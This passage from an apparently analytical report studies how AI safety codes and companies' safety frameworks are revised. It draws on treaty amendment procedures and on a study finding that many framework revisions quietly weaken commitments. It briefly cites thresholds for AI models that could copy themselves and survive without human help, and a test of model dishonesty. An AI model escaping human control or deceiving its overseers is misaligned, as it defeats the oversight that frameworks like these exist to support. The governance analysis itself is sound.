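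The example assumes that every firm matters equally and that their contributions add up. If one firm had by far the most dangerous model, keeping its old promise in force might be worth more than persuading several others to accept the new one. And if one stolen model could cause a catastrophe, extra care at four firms would not make up for a fifth that had abandoned its precautions.

It also assumes that closing version 1 wouldn't put off any of the four willing firms, and that version 1 keeps its value. An old test may reveal little about a new kind of model, so keeping version 1 open can become the wrong choice within a few years. If version 1 came to remove only 5 units per firm, keeping it open would remove 4 × 40 + 6 × 5 = 190 units, and closing it would remove more if even one of the six other firms moved to the new version.

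### What treaties suggest about strictness

The example assumes that a stricter text attracts fewer parties. Political scientists call this a trade-off between participation and depth, meaning how much an agreement changes its members' behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, warned that high compliance with a treaty may only show that it requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway. By the same reasoning, if every party signed version 2, that would be poor evidence that it was demanding.

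Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer countries, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Offers of assistance attracted more countries, and procedures for settling disputes generally did too. This suggests that the drafters of an AI code could offer help with secure servers, or a trusted way to settle complaints about testers, before weakening the requirements.

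The evidence is limited, partly because negotiators often drop provisions they expect important countries to reject. Strict provisions may therefore deter participation more than existing treaties suggest. Governments also join treaties for diplomatic reasons that a company may not share, and companies compete more directly with one another than governments do.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off depends on requiring every member to adopt the same policy. If an agreement lets members commit to different levels, it can admit a reluctant country without lowering what the others promise. Keeping version 1 open accommodates Firm A in the same way, but it works only if the willing firms don't lower their own commitments when they see Firm A allowed to stay on version 1.

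### Conditional and partial acceptance

Some firms may accept version 2 only if enough competitors do the same. Drafters can help by setting a threshold, a number of firms that must sign before any signature takes effect. Suppose four of the ten firms would sign regardless, and three more would sign if at least seven were bound. Without a threshold, the three wait, and the total is 280 units. With a threshold of seven, all seven can sign safely. If version 1 stays open for the other three, the total rises to 7 × 40 + 3 × 20 = 340.

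A threshold can also block progress. If only six firms sign, version 2 binds nobody, and the total stays at 200. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which set countries' greenhouse gas targets for 2013 to 2020, needed 144 acceptances. Governments adopted it in December 2012, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Drafters could avoid this by binding the four willing firms immediately and applying the threshold only to firms that ask for it.

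Another option is to let firms accept part of a revision. Suppose that 12 of version 2's extra 20 units come from stronger security and 8 from outside testing. If the six reluctant firms accept only the security requirement, the total rises from 280 to 352 units. But the four willing firms might then drop outside testing too. Every firm would then remove 32 units, for a total of 320, which is still better than 280. The result would be worse if many firms used this option to drop requirements they had already accepted, as the platforms did with the disinformation code in 2025.

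### Firm A under an opt-in rule

If Firm A's code uses opt-in updating and Firm A declines version 2, that version does not apply to Model M or to any model Firm A builds later. The other signatories can still decide how to describe Firm A, and an accurate public register would list it as a signatory of version 1 only, with the date it declined version 2. To distinguish refusal from delay, the code could set a 90-day deadline for answering and require publication of the names of signatories that miss it.

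The signatories could also ask Firm A for the kind of gap analysis the Commission expects. If Firm A objects to outside testers because they might leak its secrets, it could still accept the stronger security at once. It might also propose an evaluator that works only on its premises. If it objects that the tests are poor, the analysis could help the other signatories judge whether Firm A is right.

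Companies that join after the revision should have to sign version 2. Firm A can at least argue that it joined on different terms, but newcomers cannot. Closing version 1 to them also leaves existing signatories' precautions in place. Without this rule, a new developer could choose version 1's lighter duties simply because Firm A still has them.

Whether to close version 1 to Firm A as well depends on what Firm A would do without it. If its customers or the law require most of the same precautions, the other parties risk little by withdrawing its status as a signatory, and the threat of withdrawal might persuade it to sign the newer version. If Firm A takes those precautions only because it signed version 1, withdrawing its status could end all of them. Firm A has a reason to exaggerate how many precautions it would drop, so the other parties should look at what it did before it signed and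 what its contracts and regulators require.

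## Default updating, where a revision binds unless a party objects

Under default updating, version 2 binds Firm A unless it acts, whereas an opt-in rule would let it stay on version 1 by doing nothing. In the strictest form of default updating, version 2 binds Firm A even if it objects.

The weakest form of default updating is advance consent, in which a party agrees to future versions when it first signs. Under tacit acceptance, a revision takes effect on a set date for every party that has not objected. Under majority adjustment, a large enough majority can bind every party, including those that voted against the change.

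### Advance consent in software licences

The GNU General Public License, or GPL, lets anyone copy and alter a program, as long as anyone who distributes altered copies shares their code on the same terms. The Free Software Foundation, a US charity, published version 2 in 1991 and version 3 in 2007. Version 3 is stricter in some ways. The TiVo video recorder ran GPL software but would not run copies that its owner had altered. Under version 3, a company that sells such a device to consumers must give them what they need to install their own altered copies.

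Many programmers had released their work under "version 2 or any later version" of the GNU General Public License, which meant agreeing to terms that nobody had written yet. Projects that used this wording could adopt version 3 without asking each contributor, as the file-sharing program Samba did in 2007. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, had specified in 2000 that only version 2 applied to it, and he later objected to version 3's demands on device makers. The kernel is still under version 2, and changing its licence would require either the agreement of the thousands of people and companies who own parts of its code or the removal of their work.

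The GPL's phrase "or any later version" lets whoever receives the software choose which version applies. A device maker can pick version 2 and ignore version 3's stricter rules. It has to accept version 3 only if it wants later releases that the developers publish under version 3 alone. Apple, for instance, kept supplying a 2006 release of the command-line program Bash for more than a decade after newer releases moved to version 3, probably to avoid the new terms. An AI code that copied the GPL's wording would let Firm A choose version 1, so the drafters would have to bind the firm to "the latest version" instead.

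The wording "or any later version" would give a lot of power to whoever writes the latest version. Wikipedia's contributors had released their text with that phrase, under a licence related to the GPL. In 2008 the Free Software Foundation added a clause to that licence that let Wikipedia move to another organisation's licence. The site's editors voted in favour, but Wikipedia did not need each contributor's permission. Most contributors probably welcomed the change, but a company signing a safety code would want firmer limits on what the next version could contain than the GPL's, which is only that new versions will be "similar in spirit to the present version".

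### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Early treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, usually required two thirds of the member governments to accept an amendment before it took effect. As more governments joined, the number of acceptances required rose, often above what the original treaty had needed. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments made between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea (SOLAS) received enough acceptances to take effect.

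In 1974 governments agreed on a new SOLAS treaty, which included those amendments and a different procedure for making new ones. After IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts a technical amendment, governments normally have two years to object, although the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for everyone except the governments that objected, according to the treaty article on i-law, a maritime law database. Amendments to the treaty's main articles still bind only the governments that accept them.

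Suppose 99 governments belong to a treaty, and 50 accept an amendment, 10 object and 39 never reply. If the treaty requires two thirds to accept, the amendment fails by 16 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, where 34 objections are needed to block it, the amendment passes and binds the 89 governments that did not object. The replies are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether silence counts as acceptance.

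Amendments made by tacit acceptance now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. For example, a SOLAS rule requiring ships to report containers lost at sea took effect on 1 January 2026, about 19 months after its adoption in May 2024. IMO has also used tacit acceptance to set phase-out dates for single-hulled oil tankers. However, the convention that established IMO still requires two thirds of members to accept an amendment. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* records that changes to that convention adopted in November 1993 did not take effect until November 2002.

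The contrast is strong evidence that tacit acceptance makes amendments take effect sooner. But a rule in force may still have little effect on ships. IMO has no power to enforce its treaties and relies on governments, which can inspect foreign ships in their ports and stop unsafe ones from sailing. A voluntary AI code could copy the amendment procedure and still have no equivalent of these port inspections.

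Drafters would also have to decide how to count objections. In a code with ten signatories, a limit of one third would let four companies block a revision. If the drafters added a rule like SOLAS's tonnage test, perhaps based on each company's share of computing power, two or three of the largest developers might be able to block a revision. Those developers may also have the models that most need stricter rules.

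### The 2024 health regulation amendments

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. When the World Health Organization's assembly amends them, each country has a fixed period to reject the amendments. Unlike SOLAS, the Regulations do not let a set number of rejections block an amendment for every country.

On 1 June 2024 the assembly adopted a large set of amendments. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. WHO formally notified countries on 19 September 2024, giving them ten months to reject the amendments or enter reservations. According to a written answer published by the UK Parliament, the United Kingdom reviewed the amendments across government during that time, then let all of them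 take effect.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department, noted that silence would have bound the country even though it was leaving WHO. It also claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns, which is wrong because the measures WHO recommends under the Regulations are not binding. The default forced the US government to take a public position by a known date, which an opt-in rule would not have done.

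Eleven countries rejected the amendments. A country that rejects an amendment stays on the text it had before, so when the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, the Regulations existed in three versions. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, gave a count made after Palestine joined in December 2025:

| Amendments in force | Countries | Which countries |
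|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2022 and 2024 | 184 | All others, including Palestine |
| 2014 and 2022 | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| 2014 only | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The four countries in the last row had rejected the 2022 amendments, which cut the period for rejecting future changes from 18 months to 10 and the wait before those changes took effect from 24 months to 12. They kept the slower timetable, so the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026. A party that rejects a change to the amendment procedure can therefore be on a different timetable for every later revision.

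The shorter period may also have caused some of the rejections. Seven of the eleven countries said they needed parliamentary approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Germany, one of the eleven, was no longer on the list when WHO did its count. If a code gave companies 30 days to object, a company whose board meets every three months might reject a revision just to gain time.

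The Regulations offer two alternatives to complete rejection. A country that accepts an amendment but cannot change its laws in time can declare which changes remain and take up to 12 more months to make them. A country can also reject part of an amendment by entering a reservation. If at least a third of the other countries object within three months and the country keeps its reservation, the assembly can decide by majority vote that the reservation defeats the purpose of the Regulations. The amendment then does not take effect for that country until it withdraws the reservation. This makes it harder for a country to accept an amendment in name while leaving out its most important part.

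### Majority adjustment in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments can change the limits on a chemical it already covers through an adjustment, which binds every party. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

Under Article 2.9 of the *Montreal Protocol*, a proposed adjustment must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort, in which case adoption requires a two-thirds majority. Under the original 1987 text, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing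 countries and among all the others, so neither group could impose a change on the other. The parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus.

Governments used both methods at the London meeting in June 1990. They adjusted a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, to a complete phase-out by 2000, and amended the protocol to cover other chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In November 1992 they used another adjustment to bring the CFC phase-out forward to 1996. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, that adjustment bound all parties from September 1993, ten months after its adoption.

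Amendments take much longer to reach every party. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. These gases, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, ten years later. By contrast, the 2024 health amendments bound 182 of 196 countries within 16 months of adoption.

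This comparison exaggerates the value of a default, because replacing refrigerants costs more than most of what the health amendments require, and some governments may have accepted those amendments without planning to do much to implement them. The slower method has also produced results. *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

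The London Amendment also reduced the advantage of declining a revision. The treaty restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Under the amendment, a party to the treaty that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical. A country that refused the limits on methyl chloroform could therefore lose export markets for it while keeping its other rights as a party.

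Adjustments can loosen limits as well as tighten them. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) sets out one that allowed further uses of some chemicals that had replaced CFCs, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. These uses were narrow and probably sensible. But an AI code with the same procedure would let a majority weaken a safety requirement for everyone, including companies that wanted to keep it, unless the drafters allowed majorities only to make requirements stricter.

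### Defaults in AI law and proposals

The EU's AI Act already uses default updating for an important threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Developers have no right to object, so for them the procedure resembles majority adjustment.

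Under the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, by contrast, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government can block a change by not replying. This protects governments from duties they don't want, but the International Maritime Organization's early treaties became outdated even though amendments needed acceptance from only two thirds of members.

Some proposals for international AI governance borrow from shipping and aviation. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would set standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose regulation met them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. If the organisation tightened its standards, a country that declined to follow could lose its certificate and its access to those markets. Like the ozone treaty's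 trade rule, this would make declining a revision costly. But it depends on governments' control over their borders, and the signatories of a voluntary code have no such control over Firm A's customers.

### What a default changes when a company can leave

Even without enforcement, a default can affect companies that have no strong opinion about a revision. Let *v* be a company's net benefit from accepting version 2, which is negative if acceptance costs more than it brings in. Let *e* be the cost of responding at all, including legal review and board time, and *p* the damage to the company's reputation from objecting in public. Under an ordinary opt-in rule, the company accepts if

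*v* > *e*

Under tacit acceptance, it stays silent and accepts if

*v* > −(*e* + *p*)

Suppose *e* is $0.5 million and *p* is $1.5 million. The default then changes the outcome for companies whose net benefit lies between −$2 million and $0.5 million. Firm A objects if version 2 would cost it $8 million more than it brought in. If an opt-in code also published the names of companies that did not sign, refusing would hurt Firm A's reputation about as much under either rule. A default would then matter mainly for companies that would otherwise never get round to answering.

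The ten-firm example used for opt-in updating also illustrates the possible effects of default updating. Each firm removes 20 units of risk under version 1 and 40 under version 2. Four firms would accept version 2 under any rule, three are nearly indifferent, and three, including Firm A, oppose it. A firm that leaves the code is assumed to drop all its precautions.

| Rule | Outcome | Units removed |
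|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Four accept, six stay on version 1 | 280 |
| Tacit acceptance | Seven accept, three object and stay on version 1 | 340 |
| Majority adjustment | All ten comply | 400 |
| Majority adjustment | Nine comply, one leaves | 360 |
| Majority adjustment | Eight comply, two leave | 320 |
| Majority adjustment | Seven comply, three leave | 280 |

Majority adjustment does better than tacit acceptance only if at least two of the three opposed firms would rather comply than leave. If firms that left kept half their precautions, one complying firm would be enough to match tacit acceptance. The ozone treaty could use majority adjustment partly because parties that left would have faced trade restrictions. A company that left the White House Accord would lose little except its public association with it.

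A notice period for withdrawal would help a little. If a revision takes effect *E* months after its adoption and a withdrawal takes *W* months, a company that gives notice on the day of adoption is still bound by the revision for *W* − *E* months, if *W* is larger than *E*. With a twelve-month notice period and revisions that take effect after six months, Firm A would have to comply with version 2 for six months. Signatories of the EU code can withdraw at any time, so they could avoid a revision entirely by leaving before it takes effect. Even with a long notice period, a company determined to leave could stop complying early unless a regulator or its customers could hold it to the code.

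The table also assumes that companies bound by silence do what version 2 requires. A company that overlooked the notice has probably not installed more secure servers. The signatories could ask each company for a short report on how it has carried out the revision and publish the names of those that don't send one. The reports would bring back some of the paperwork the default was meant to avoid, but without them nobody would know whether the three extra acceptances had reduced any risk.

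### Firm A under each form

If version 1 had required Firm A to follow the latest version of the code, declining version 2 would break that promise. But a cautious company might have refused to sign such an open-ended promise, as Torvalds did for Linux. Firm A would be more likely to agree if version 1 allowed revisions only to testing and security, let an outside evaluator confirm that each change served those purposes, and stated whether the changes applied to models already on sale, such as Model M.

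Under tacit acceptance, the signatories could give Firm A six months to object and require it to publish its reasons for any objection. If it only needed more time to install new servers, it could get an extension, as countries can under the health regulations. If it objected only to outside testing, the other signatories could review that objection. If they decided that outside testing was essential to version 2, Firm A could no longer call itself a version 2 signatory.

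Majority adjustment suits changes to duties that Firm A has already accepted. If version 1 requires signatories to protect their models' weights from theft, a two-thirds majority might raise the standard for everyone. A requirement for outside testing before release would be a new duty, so under the ozone treaty's division it would bind only the companies that accept it. But drafters would need to define the boundary between the two kinds of change carefully, because a large enough increase in a security standard could cost Firm A more than a new duty would.

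The default rule has to be in version 1 of the code. If Firm A signed a code without one, adding it later would itself be a revision that Firm A could decline. IMO had the same problem in 1974, when governments put tacit acceptance into a new SOLAS treaty. Each government had to accept that treaty expressly, and it took effect in May 1980.

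## How AI developers have revised their own safety frameworks

Under both opt-in and default updating, somebody proposes a stricter version and Firm A has to respond. But in its own safety framework, Firm A can replace a rule it dislikes with a looser one. This can also weaken a common code that leaves the details to each company's framework, as the Seoul commitments do. Firm A could sign version 2 of the code and then loosen the framework that puts it into practice.

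### How Zhu compared old and new versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, along with whatever each company had published to explain the revision. The study left out seven other pairs, including five for which Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked.

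Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company says it will follow a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The twelve pairs contain 710 of them. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the new version as additions.

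Zhu counted only material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment requires. Replacing "will be updated" with "may be updated if deemed necessary" is a material weakening, but renumbering a threshold is not a material change. If a company made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of each material change. A change is announced if the explanation identifies it and its direction, even as part of a group of similar changes. It is partially announced if the company mentions the commitment or its group but not what happened to it, and silent if the company doesn't mention it at all. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate is

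strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its framework in April 2025 and listed twelve changes. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The unannounced changes make up 24% of the total, or 57% if the partially announced ones are included. OpenAI listed its new clause on competitors' safeguards, but didn't mention that it had replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

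### More loosening than tightening

Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

| Revision | Changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | New commitments | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 57 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
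| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 30 of 32 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 23 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 of 24 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 of 13 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 of 15 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 of 66 | 22 | No explanation published | No explanation published |

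The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened something falls to 48%. Every change counts equally in both percentages, regardless of importance, so Anthropic's removal of a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances counts as much as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

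The main exceptions are the revisions Google DeepMind and Meta made in April 2026. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones, but it also relaxed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rule still forbids outside release unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or below. xAI weakened only one of the four commitments it changed between August and December 2025.

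Several companies removed numbers from their thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered models that could substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", and covers a model only once people have used it to achieve that acceleration. xAI had required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before releasing a model. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with a general judgement of whether each risk was acceptable. Outsiders could have checked a test result against the old limit, but would find it much harder to show that xAI had misjudged whether a risk was acceptable.

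### What companies left out of their explanations

Zhu counted 392 material changes in the eight revisions that companies explained. On the strict reading, which treats vaguely mentioned changes as silent, 252 (64%) were silent. The lenient reading excludes those changes, leaving 118 (30%). For example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions but didn't mention that it had dropped the number. If the test is only whether a company disclosed something about each section of its framework, the rates fall to 49% and 20%.

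Companies were less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to leave out the direction of a change when it was a weakening. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 was one of the more open revisions by these measures, yet the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

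Anyone who relies on a company's own explanation of a revision will get too favourable a picture of it. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies meant to hide anything. The staff who write a changelog may just be proud of the new procedures they worked on.

Longer explanations did not reliably reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, yet 58 of that version's 86 material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have a lower share of silent changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

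Some companies also replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless corrections. In March 2025, however, Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. Both files were called version 1.1. If a code kept Meta bound to "version 1.1" after a revision, the parties would first have to establish which of the two files it meant.

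### How reliable the counts are

Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, and Zhu, who designed the rules, was the only human to review it. An independent human check would be especially useful for Anthropic's revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes counted in the silent revision rates. The finding that most changes to existing commitments loosen them still holds without Anthropic's revisions, at 67%.

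Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, mostly because they drew the line between full and partial announcement differently. During Zhu's own checks, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is steadier, but it depends on counting a vague mention of a change as no announcement.

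Zhu's individual classifications are also open to dispute. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0 instead let two senior officers approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the required safeguards. Zhu classifies this change as a silent weakening. A company that applied the new test honestly might be about as safe as before, but the test also makes it easier for a company to persuade itself that it has passed.

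The study doesn't compare AI with other industries, so it doesn't show whether 64% is unusually high. It also measures texts rather than behaviour. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped general release of new advanced models. Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its framework as current. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, described its recent voluntary steps as ones "which we hope to formalize over time". A company can thus act more cautiously than its framework requires, but until it writes the new practice into the framework, it can drop the practice without revising anything.

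In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the direction of revisions from a smaller comparison. They traced revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Zhu used some of their examples to set the coding rules, so the two studies are not fully independent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues also scored the same twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was Anthropic's 34%, and the median was 18%.

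The low scores affect how much a weakening matters. Many of these promises were too vague to hold a company to, so loosening them changes little. A weakening matters more when a company removes one of the few measurable limits, as Google DeepMind and xAI did.

### When loosening is a correction

Companies wrote their first frameworks with almost no experience of running them, and some early promises were badly designed. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests. Zhu's method counts the longer interval as a weakening, though the tests may have improved.

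Anthropic changed another early rule, which covered models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Version 1.0 automatically required stronger safeguards for such a model. Version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the model would not yet need the stronger safeguards. If that judgement was right, Anthropic would have spent money and time under the original rule on safeguards that were not yet needed.

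GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the revision that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. These points are compatible, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, but removing it gives competitors a precedent for removing theirs.

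The timing of a revision can help show whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic stopped requiring its stronger security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that an insider stealing the weights would do little to increase it. That may be correct, but the company reached this view just as the wider requirement was about to become a burden, so outsiders have more reason to examine the argument.

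On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research so that a model would not cross it while overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company said it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, where progress keeps accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had a week later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic published both wordings and its reason for the change, so others can debate where that threshold belongs.

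### Anthropic's redlines and the revision that lacked one

Anthropic keeps online all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which date from September 2023 to July 2026. Five of the eight revisions come with a redline. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

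The changelog for version 3.4 describes five changes and the reasoning behind most of them. One change narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some details had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which gives employees who disagree a specific reason to dispute.

Zhu tested how much a redline adds by tracing the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's safety framework. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic had weakened four and added one. It described the changes as "mostly clarificatory". The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries published with it did not fully announce two of them. However, a redline marks punctuation fixes and weakened commitments the same way, and it does not show whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. None of Anthropic's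 texts stated the direction for two of the five changes.

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. The changelog has only a short entry that calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to Anthropic (2026), a post explaining the company's thinking. In the post, Anthropic was frank about loosening its unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to another document.

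That other document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but by the time Zhu collected the texts, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Readers could see Anthropic's description of the changes but could not check it against the earlier texts. Anthropic documents changes to its separate list of safety goals better. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of every goal that the company has completed or significantly changed.

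A redline is also easier to produce for a small revision than for a rewrite, where most of the page would be marked. But readers need the most help with a rewrite, because they can't easily match the old commitments to the new ones. Anthropic could have published a table with each old commitment beside its replacement, or a note that there was none.

### Legal duties when a company revises its framework

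California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

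Suppose Firm A's framework requires outside testing before release. On 1 March it deletes that requirement, on 10 March it releases a model without outside testing, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework with a justification, meeting the 30-day deadline. Whether it complied with its framework on 10 March depends on whether the old text, still the only public version, continued to bind it. The law makes the omission hard to hide, because the report Firm A must publish with each new frontier model has to include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic's rule of publishing a new version before it takes effect would make clear which version applied.

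Companies that sign the EU code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must provide a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that neither the code nor SB 53 requires enough detail. A company can justify a revision in general terms, or report that it made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", without listing the commitments it weakened. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text.

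The AI Office already receives the old and new versions from signatories, so it could draw up such a list itself. California officials could do the same from published texts if they kept copies. But this would take effort, and the company already has the information when it writes the revision.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed that state's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A company that operates in all three states could loosen its framework only as far as the strictest state law allows, unless it wrote a separate framework for each state.

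President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, described the federal government in November 2026 as still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses. By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state rules. Such a law could end the duty to justify revisions, and American developers outside the EU code could then revise their frameworks without explanation again.

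### Whether enforcement rewards a weaker text

If a company can pay a fine for breaking its own promises but not for failing to make them, it has a reason to promise less. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of keeping a promise in the framework, such as customers' trust. Let *q* be the chance that the company breaks it in a given year, *d* the chance that the authorities then act, and *F* the resulting cost. The company keeps the promise in its text if

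*b* > *q* × *d* × *F*

Suppose Firm A promises to test its models every three months and has a 20% chance of missing a deadline in any year. If the authorities impose a $1 million fine for half of such breaches, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. Firm A would delete the promise if its benefit were $60,000 a year. It could also extend the interval to six months. If that cut the chance of missing a deadline to 4%, the expected cost would fall to $20,000 and the looser promise would be worth retaining.

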